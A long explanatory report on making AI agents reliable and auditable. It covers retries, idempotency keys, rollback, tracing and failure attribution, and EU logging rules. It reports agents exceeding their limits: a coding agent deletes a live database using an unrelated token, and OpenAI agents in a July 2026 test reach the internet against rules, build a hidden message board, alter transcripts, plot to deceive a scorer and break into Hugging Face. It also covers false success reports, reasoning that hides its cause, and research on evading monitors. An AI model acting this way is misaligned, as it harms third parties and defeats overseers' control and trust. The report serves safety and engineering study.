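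Someone who just wants the work done has probably seen more improvement than the overall score suggests. But the agents are inconsistent, and this matters more when nobody reviews their output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't cover the best current models.

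### Replaying a run after a crash

When a server crashes, the simplest remedy is to run the task again from the start. This works for a program that does the same thing every time. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains that it doesn't work for agents because the model may produce a different output the second time, and the agent may repeat actions that have already taken effect.

Durable execution avoids this by saving the result of each step as it finishes. After a crash, the software goes through the record from the beginning and reuses each saved model output or tool result instead of calling the model or tool again. Temporal (2025), which makes such software, says an agent can then resume where it left off without making different decisions. The code that arranges the steps has to behave the same way every time, but the model doesn't. Google's *Durable AI agent with Gemini and Temporal*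 shows how to build an agent in which every model call and tool call is a saved step.

A crash in the middle of a step is harder to handle. Suppose an agent has to refund $40 of a $120 order:

1. The agent reads the order, and the harness saves the result.
2. The model decides to refund $40, and the harness saves the decision.
3. The harness saves a unique operation number, refund-7121, and sends it to the payment service with the request.
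4. The payment service pays the customer $40 and stores the number.
5. The server crashes before the harness can save the reply.

After the restart, the harness recovers the order and the decision from its record. The record also shows that it was about to send a refund, but not whether the payment went through. Sending a new request might pay the customer twice, and giving up might leave the customer unpaid. The harness therefore resends the same request with the same number, refund-7121. If the payment service has already paid that refund, it returns the original result without paying again. Otherwise it pays now, so the customer gets $40 once in either case.

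Engineers call such a number an idempotency key. It works only if the harness saves it before sending the request and the payment service checks it. When retrying, the harness also needs to reuse the saved decision. If it called the model again, the model might choose $45 and a new number, which the service would treat as a separate refund.

An agent can avoid making a payment twice and still be unable to find out whether the first payment went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built a harness that keeps a record of actions, uses unique numbers and, after a crash, checks what the outside system did. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, this harness never repeated an action, while simpler versions repeated 117. When Xu switched off only the check after a crash, the harness still repeated no actions, but in all 100 trials in which the crash came just after the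 action, it could not determine whether the action had happened.

The version with all the safeguards performed about a seventh as many actions per second as the least protected version. The trials used saved model outputs, so they excluded the time a model takes to respond. The slowdown may be hardly noticeable in an agent that waits many seconds for each response.

### When the agent decides whether to retry

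Often a request times out without anything crashing, and the agent has to decide what to do. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in this situation over 25,930 runs, with simulated services for billing, email, software releases and similar work. The table shows how often the six strongest models caused a duplicate, such as a second charge.

| What happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
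|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply was lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds later | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

The strong models handled lost replies well because, before retrying, they checked whether the action had already happened. This check failed when the first request was still in progress. The agent found nothing and sent a second request, and both took effect.

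Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. A request may be lost for good, or it may take effect later than the agent is willing to wait. The agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases until the delayed request takes effect. It has to resend the request to finish the job in the first case, so it will also resend it in the second and cause a duplicate.

Waiting longer helps if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. In tests with delays from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that had to wait an hour before checking and retrying completed each action exactly once in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every action accepted a unique number, the figure was 92% and the average run took less than a minute.

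Across a wider range of faults, offering these numbers reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the number off the first request or changed it when they retried. A harness can prevent both by assigning the numbers itself. With hidden retries, where software below the model automatically resent failed requests, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

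The agents' final reports did not help find these mistakes. In the main experiment, the agent reported that the task was complete in 90% of runs with a duplicate.

### Going back to before a mistake

Durable execution resumes an agent's work from the point where it stopped, with any earlier mistakes still in place. To undo a mistake, the agent has to return to an earlier point. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint of the agent's history and files each time the model makes a decision. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint to return to. The software then restores the saved history and files and adds a note about what the agent learned from the failed attempt.

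Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on 82 engineering assignments. Agents that could return to an earlier state completed more assignments than agents that kept repairing their current work or agents that started over with notes from earlier attempts. Having another model block unsafe actions didn't consistently help.

Mistakes were easier to notice in the test than they often are in practice, because the software reported the first failed requirement each time an agent submitted its work. Without that information, an agent that rarely catches its own errors may never try going back. The checkpoints also cover only files in the agent's working folder, so they can't reverse a network request or a change to an outside service, though a compensating action sometimes can.

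### Faults that retrying repeats

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced 15 kinds of fault into three teams of agents. They took the tasks each team normally solved and measured how many it could still solve with each fault.

Retries worked well against simple technical faults. When the researchers corrupted a tool call, for example by breaking its format, retries repaired the call every time they ran, although the agents didn't always finish the task. Fixed rules also worked well against repeated or misdirected messages. MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes software in stages, filtered these messages out and still solved more than 93% of its usual tasks.

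Bad instructions did far more damage. When the researchers made the user's request vague or contradictory, MetaGPT solved at most 13.7% of its usual tasks. Table-Critic, a team that answers questions about tables and has an agent review the answers, solved 17% to 41%. Retrying doesn't help much, because every attempt starts from the same faulty request. In one example, a shop's program had to give 10% off orders over $100 but never more than $5 off. No program can do both, so the agents should ask the user, but some of the teams had no way to do that.

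According to the study's summary, designs with a review loop survive over 40% of the faults that break step-by-step designs. But the researchers tested each team on a different benchmark, so some of that difference may come from the tasks.

Table-Critic was also the team in which GPT-5 did much worse than DeepSeek-V3, because the GPT-5 reviewing agent obeyed an instruction to accept answers without checking them. A safeguard written only into an agent's instructions depends on the instructions being right and the agent following them.

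### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing.

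The agent ran into a problem with login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token, a code that gives software access to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent deleted the volume, which held the live database, with a single command that took nine seconds.

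The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but nobody disputes the command it ran.

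*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, gives the same main events. The command came with a valid token, so Railway's API carried it out immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the API had no such delay.

Crane wrote that every token gave full access. Abdelwahab says that Railway also offered narrower tokens, but admits that its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the data could be saved. Railway, which keeps disaster backups at another site, later recovered the database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the recovery. According to Railway's *Changelog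 #0288* (2026), the 48-hour delay now also applies to volumes deleted through the programming interface.

### Where undo ends

Retries and durable execution would not have helped PocketOS, because nothing had crashed and the command worked the first time. A unique operation number would only have ensured that the agent deleted the volume once. A checkpoint of the agent's files would not have included a volume stored at another company.

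Railway's 48-hour delay is an improvement and would have helped, but it only works if somebody notices the deletion in time. In a thread on Railway's forum, *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a customer asked for a project back after the 48 hours had passed. A Railway employee answered that the company had permanently removed it and kept no snapshots. Undo also can't reverse what happens before the data is restored. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without their bookings. Some actions can't be undone at all, such as emailing private data to the wrong person.

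Permission limits work earlier, by stopping the action. If Crane's token had covered only web addresses, Railway would have refused the command, whatever the agent had guessed. PocketOS had safety rules in the agent's instructions, but the agent broke them. Crane therefore argues that enforcement belongs in the tokens and in the services that carry out commands. Crane also wants backups kept apart from the data they protect, so that one command can't destroy both. Amazon's Kiro team limits permissions to some extent, by giving the agent that investigates its alarms read-only access to the team's cloud accounts.

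A team can't always withhold a dangerous permission, because some agents need it to do their jobs, as a refund agent needs to send money. The payment service can still refuse any refund larger than the original order and limit the total refunded each day. With a limit of $500 a day, an agent that starts misapplying the refund policy on Friday evening can lose at most $1,500 before someone checks its work on Monday morning.

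## Does the log show what the agents did?

The person who checks the refund agent on Monday morning has to work out what it did over the weekend. The agent's own summary is quickest to read, but it may be wrong. The transcript has every input, tool call and result, but it covers only one agent. When several agents share files, the order in which they acted may explain a failure, and no single transcript contains that order. A trace can show it because it links the steps of all the agents in one record.

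### A lead agent and two workers

Suppose a developer asks a lead agent to fix a rounding error in invoice totals and add a page that lists unpaid invoices. The lead agent gives each job to a different worker, and both workers use the same folder. The harness logs every operation as a span. Each span contains its own identifier, the identifier of the span that led to it (its parent), a time, and a trace identifier shared by all the spans. Spans 1 to 3 also contain the exact model version and the full instructions each agent received, while the others contain the complete tool call and its output.

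| Span | Parent | Agent | Time | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Lead | 10:00:00 | Takes the developer's request | Starts two workers |
| 2 | 1 | Worker A | 10:00:10 | Starts on the rounding error | Reports success at 10:01:55 |
| 3 | 1 | Worker B | 10:00:10 | Starts on the new page | Reports success at 10:03:00 |
| 4 | 2 | Worker A | 10:00:20 | Reads invoice.py, version 7 | Totals are in dollars |
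| 5 | 3 | Worker B | 10:00:25 | Reads invoice.py, version 7 | Totals are in dollars |
| 6 | 2 | Worker A | 10:01:30 | Changes invoice.py to version 8 | Totals are now in cents |
| 7 | 2 | Worker A | 10:01:45 | Runs the invoice tests | All pass |
| 8 | 3 | Worker B | 10:02:40 | Creates unpaid.py, version 1 | Page treats totals as dollars |
| 9 | 3 | Worker B | 10:02:50 | Runs the page's tests, which use made-up totals | All pass |

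In the earlier mix-up between dollars and cents, a customer who owes $108 sees a debt of $10,800, but neither worker's transcript contains an error.

The trace makes the mistake easy to find. For each write, a program compares the latest version the agent had read of each item with the version that was current at the time of the write. At span 8, worker B had last read version 7 of invoice.py, but version 8 had existed for 70 seconds. The stored results of spans 4 and 6 show that the unit changed between the two versions. The parent links lead back to span 1, where the developer can check whether the lead agent told either worker which unit to use.

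A mismatch like this doesn't prove that the stale read caused the fault, since an agent may read a file and not use it. The check also depends on knowing the correct order of the spans. If the workers run on different machines whose clocks disagree by two minutes, the timestamps could put span 8 before span 6. The software that stores the files can avoid this by numbering all changes in a single sequence.

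### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Most of these fields have standard names, or will soon. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs record traces and send them to monitoring tools. Its conventions for generative AI define spans for model calls, agent runs, plans, tool calls and whole workflows. Related conventions for MCP describe how to pass the trace identifier to outside tools, so the tools' work can appear in the same trace.

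OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every span for an agent run to name the operation and the model's provider. The span should also include the agent's name, version and ID, and the conversation's ID, when these are available. Recording the agent's instructions and messages is optional, and the conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data.

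The conventions are not finished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that it had no official release by 21 August. Holloran (2026) notes in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in it still had the status "Development" on 4 December, so names can still change. Greptime (2026) lists past revisions in five successive versions, one of which renamed the field for the model's provider.

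Even a stable name doesn't guarantee a consistent meaning. The convention counts cached text, which the provider has already processed and charges less for, as part of a model's input. OpenAI's count does the same, but Anthropic's main input count leaves cached text out. Holloran warns that a developer who copies both providers' counts into one chart without adjusting them will make heavily cached Anthropic calls look almost free.

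Companies are adopting the conventions anyway. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that exports traces from its platform. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which agents write much of the code that produces traces, and engineers review it.

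For the invoice example, a standard trace would include the parent links, times, models and tool calls. But the April 2026 list of fields for agent spans identifies only the data source an agent used, not the version of an item it read, so a developer who wants to find stale reads has to add a field for the version. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but an investigator may need a trace that the system didn't keep.

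### Which agent, and which step?

Supporters of detailed logging expect logs to reveal the cause of a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find that cause from logs. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If a run has several, the earliest counts as the cause. Their Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems. For each failure, a model must name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred.

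The best results were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Three human experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

Part of the difficulty was that the logs contained the agents' outputs but not their inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably explained from such logs. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, adds each agent's full input, its configuration and the design of the system. With all this information, a model found the right step 30% of the time. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without the configuration and system design as well. Letting the model re-run the system from a suspected step raised the figure to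 33%.

Later methods also scored higher on Who&When. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how each decision depended on earlier ones, found the exact step in 46% of the runs from automatically designed teams and 29% of those from a hand-built team.

Errors are harder to trace in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, collects 1,140 failures, with a median of 48 steps after the original error. In one, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the price of a two-night stay. Later agents checked the plan and corrected a different sum, but the hotel price stayed wrong to the end.

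| Benchmark and method | Average steps per run | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best 2025 results | 22 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, *FALAT* (automatically designed teams) | Not given separately | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Who&When, *FALAT* (hand-built team) | Not given separately | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| TraceElephant, with re-running | Not reported | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, best method | 156 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

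The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, the models and the definition of a step differ. TraceElephant's figures also come from tests in which the model had the correct answer to the original task. Without it, the exact-step figure fell to 27.6%. A method's accuracy can also vary widely between benchmarks. On LongRCA Bench, *FALAT*'s method found only 2.8% of the steps, though with a different model. The best method there identified the right agent 51.1% of the time, not far above the 40.3% that would come from always blaming the role most often at fault in each set of tasks.

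A similar shortcut can inflate accuracy figures for identifying the step at fault. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Most of their agents had given up, and such failures are conventionally labelled at the point where the agent stopped. When the researchers replayed 596 failed runs, only 66 had a step after which success was no longer possible. On those 66, blaming the last step did little better than chance. The researchers recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind, and some published methods still do well by that measure.

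People also often disagree about which step caused a failure. When two people independently labelled the same failure for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs of labels were more than 20 steps apart. Expert reviewers settled the differences, but *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as real ambiguity about the cause.

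The invoice failure is ambiguous in this way. The fault would have been prevented if the lead agent had specified the unit, if worker A had kept the old one, or if worker B had read the file again before writing. If blame goes to the earliest decisive error, the lead agent is responsible. TraceElephant instead blames a later checker if it was that agent's job to catch the mistake. For a team that wants to prevent a repeat, knowing all three missed opportunities is more useful than naming one agent as responsible.

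These results don't show whether logs can explain concurrency failures, which arise because actions overlap. Both Who&When and TraceElephant leave out such failures, since exactly one agent acts at each step. Comparing versions may find them more reliably than having a model read a long log, because the comparison requires no judgment until it finds a mismatch.

### False reports of success

An agent's final report is a poor substitute for a log. Both agents in the canary case reported success, and so did most of the agents that had unknowingly caused a duplicate in Li's tests. These agents lacked the information that would have revealed the mistake, so they probably weren't hiding anything.

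But models sometimes report actions they never took. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of OpenAI's o3 that claimed to have run code on a laptop, although it had no tool for running code. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that 4.8% of o3's responses in realistic ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering. These figures are for chat, and an agent that writes a report after every task has many more chances to make a false claim. Agents also misstate smaller details. When Khan asked agents which shared items they had used, 32% of the claims were false according to a model judge and 49% according to a person.

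A second model that reads the transcript may not notice a false report. Naagarajan and Streif asked a model to judge 660 customer-service runs, and it called 99% of them failures. They then ranked the runs by the judge's confidence in that verdict and measured the chance that a randomly chosen failed run ranked above a randomly chosen successful one. The judge scored 0.433, while guessing would score 0.5. They also cite a study in which none of 25 combinations of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on a related benchmark.

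Judges struggle because success in these tasks depends on the final state of a database, and an agent can end with a polite message whether it succeeded or failed. Checking the database itself is more reliable. For the refund agent, that means comparing its report with the payment service's list of refunds.

### What recorded reasoning explains

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the harness keeps that text, an investigator can read what an agent wrote before it deleted a volume or retried a payment, which may explain why it did so. The full reasoning is often unavailable, because some providers return only a summary, and Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's agent spans don't expose a model's private reasoning.

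Even when a log includes an agent's reasoning, that reasoning can leave out the real cause of what the agent did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that gave away an answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning looked like an ordinary argument for the answer. In a survey of failed agent teams, Cemri and colleagues also found that agents sometimes reason towards one action and take another.

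Reasoning is still useful for catching misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied agents that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only their actions and outputs caught 60%. When the researchers penalised agents in training for writing about cheating, the agents learned to cheat without writing about it. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, tested more models and tasks and again found that reading the reasoning usually worked better than watching actions alone.

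These results are compatible because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, but can't easily plan a long series of actions that way. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models had trouble hiding their intentions when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. An investigator can therefore treat an incriminating passage as a strong lead, but can't clear an agent just because its reasoning looks innocent.

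Evidence from 2026 suggests that transcripts in general leave out information the model has. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that used a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The monitor compared each run with successful ones and scored 0.787 at telling failures from successes, while a similar comparison of the transcripts' text scored 0.551. The text did much better in another set of runs, where a different model played the customer, so the size of the gap depends on the test. Most customers of commercial models couldn't use this kind of monitor, because only someone who runs the model can record its activations.

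### Records the agent cannot change

An agent that can run commands on the computer that stores its transcript may be able to edit or delete the transcript. Agents altered transcripts during the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. An agent can also destroy a log by accident, for example when it clears a full disk.

The harness, or the service that carries out the agent's requests, should therefore write the log and send it to a separate machine that the agent has no permission to change. Chen and colleagues recorded their traces with a program that sat between the agents and the models and copied everything they exchanged. S-Bus's record of requests also doesn't depend on the agents' accounts of what they read.

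An agent's harness records only what passes through it. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the harness logs the command, but the script may change fifty files without another tool call. To find out which files changed, an investigator needs records from the operating system or the storage service.

Append-only storage accepts new records but refuses to change or delete old ones. This protects the log from agents and from most employees, but an administrator who controls the storage can usually turn the protection off. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same one. The log stores a fingerprint with each record that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

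*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ followed by record *n*)

If someone changes record 50 in a log of 100, the fingerprints of that record and every later one no longer match. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate those fingerprints, so the operator has to send the latest one to an outside party regularly. An auditor who has the fingerprint of record 100 can detect a change to any of the first 100 records, but not to later ones.

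A valid chain doesn't prove that the records were true when the software wrote them. If an agent falsely reports that the tests passed and the harness logs the report, the chain preserves the false report. A valid chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. The best check for missing actions is to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps. For example, a refund that appears in the bank's records but not in the company's log shows that the log is incomplete.

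### Logs that the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and some AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most coding and research agents fall outside this category.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, when they design the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including those that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
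| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Organisations that use the system | Keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |

Other laws can change the six-month minimum, particularly those on data protection. The articles don't require a hash chain or a record of which version of each item an agent read. A company could therefore meet these duties and still be unable to find the stale read in the invoice example.

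The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Why not log everything?

A full log of an agent's inputs contains whatever the agent has read, which may include customers' messages, medical details, passwords and access tokens. If the harness had logged the file where the PocketOS agent found its token, anyone who could read the log could have deleted the database too. Holloran points out that companies often protect their monitoring tools less strictly than their databases, which is one reason to leave prompts out of traces by default.

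A log that saves the model's whole input at every step also grows quickly, because the harness resends the history each time. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the run produces 200,000 tokens of new text, but the log holds about 10 million. The harness can avoid most of this by saving only what each step added. When it shortens the history to fit the context window, it also has to save the shortened version, or nobody will be able to tell what input the model received.

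No one will ever read most of the logs a company stores. Automatic monitors can narrow the search, but they raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor catches half of them while also flagging 10% of the good runs. It flags 120 runs, and only 25 of them are failures. The Who&When experts needed 27 minutes per run, and at that rate reading all 120 would take about 54 hours. Naagarajan and Streif therefore suggest using such a monitor to decide which runs people review first, not to replace the review.

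A company can keep identifiers, parent links, times, tool names and item versions for every run, since these take little space and are enough to detect many stale reads. It can store messages and file contents separately, remove passwords from them, restrict access more tightly and delete them sooner. If the hash chain covers a fingerprint of each message rather than the message itself, the company can later delete a customer's text without breaking the chain. It makes sense to keep the full inputs longer for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as a refund.

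## The July 2026 incident: agents that built their own message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate during a test in which OpenAI meant each to work alone. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had given these agents a leader, a forum or a shared task list, so what they did is evidence of how agents organise themselves without any of these. Investigators had to reconstruct the events from logs, some of which the agents had altered.

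Two accounts came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI that covers May to July. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

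### Notes in a package store

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes with little or no internet access. The agents installed software from a package store, a server inside OpenAI's network that holds copies of common programs. They shared one login, so each agent could see what the others had written there.

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in the store asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules.

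On 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff who responded traced the activity to the test. They saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. The agents stayed active for another week, until their traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, tightened access to the store and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.

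The logs worked on 27 June, quickly leading staff to the right test and server. But OpenAI had no rule that made unauthorized communication by agents a reason to stop.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability.

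Many of the tasks can't be done as written, because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone reach the flag. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI's agents searched their surroundings and found each other, whereas Anthropic's early research agents had kept searching the web.

### From questions to shared projects

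The main board began late on 8 July with an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841. It had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed other agents using the rebuilt store. It created a folder whose name was a request for help. Agents that found the folder quickly worked out how to reply in the same way. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

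By 13 July, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues sorted most of them by patterns in the text, so the counts are approximate.

| Kind of entry | Number, 7 to 13 July |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Shared files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as claiming a task or asking others to wait | 3,810 |
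| Automatic status reports | 3,115 |

Questions were most common on the first evening. Agents then increasingly shared ideas, and within two days most messages belonged to a few large projects. All of these projects grew out of a mistaken belief about how the test was scored. The agents had soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the scorer described in the paper, so an agent could have submitted its flag and passed.

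Other mistakes spread through the board too. The agents' sandboxes sometimes restarted without warning. One agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no restarts came at that time.

### A coordinator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841's first message, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined the board. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent became the most important coordinator of the projects to deceive the scorer. It wrote in its reasoning that "too many duplicate efforts" were a problem, and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents.

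Wijk and colleagues estimate that while the coordinator was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, with its share falling from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that began with the coordinator.

The result resembled Cursor's tree of planners and workers, but was much looser. Agents other than the coordinator sent about nine-tenths of the assignments, and no software forced agents to accept them. The coordinator may have had more influence than the chief executive in Anthropic's game experiment because it had the notes of the agent that started the board and a budget that let it keep working after others had stopped.

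Wijk and colleagues think the agents did some things together that even a very long-lived single agent could not have done. But by 13 July the agents had found no general way to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### HOLD, VETO and owner

Agents that shared files and servers soon needed rules for changing them, and they developed their own vocabulary for this. They used HOLD to ask other agents to wait and VETO to reject a proposal. Only the "owner" of something was supposed to change it, which is the same one-writer rule that Cognition and Cursor built into their products.

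In one case the rule worked well. A file that a team wanted to keep disappeared from the store, and its owner stopped answering. Another agent on the team had a copy but hesitated, asking in its reasoning, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It recalled an earlier case where an agent had waited a while and then stepped in. It announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the copy. The owner later returned and thanked it.

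But the rules were conventions that the store did not enforce. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as permission. Another posted a HOLD, then found that someone had changed its team's repository anyway.

Any agent could also post under another's name. On 13 July, one did so by accident and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages with digital keys, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

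Agents also invented mailboxes, because the list of all messages had grown too long to read comfortably. The first mailbox stayed empty. A second agent independently had the same idea five hours later, and the practice spread after others saw its mailbox in use. Over 19,000 messages eventually went through mailboxes.

### Agents that gave up their own task

Some experiments to find out how the scorer worked could ruin the run of the agent that tried them. The coordinator assigned recruiters to look for volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. One volunteer's run ended right after its experiment. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

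Recruiters could be insistent. One told a reluctant agent that the experiment would save hundreds of others and asked it to "please honor commit". The agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice." Wijk and colleagues aren't certain that the agent went through with the experiment. The agent that first proposed this kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt because the risk to its task seemed greater than the benefit to the group.

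Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the correct flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. In fact, they could have submitted the flag and passed. Unlike Cursor's equal agents, they took on risky work that mainly helped the other agents. This may be because OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, but the investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour.

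### Why about 700 agents joined the attack

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records from earlier ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, in the process misusing an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies.

Once one agent had found a way in and others had shared it on the board, most of the rest joined within hours. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons for joining that 100 agents gave during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs, and 66 wanted logins or servers that the group could use. Another agent's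 need was a less common reason, with 21 mentioning help for their peers, and 25 had a direct assignment. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, but if they are roughly right, most agents joined because they saw an opportunity on the board rather than because they were told to.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

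Ethical objections seldom changed what the agents did, but there were exceptions. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen access. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request a private dataset. An agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the email was never sent.

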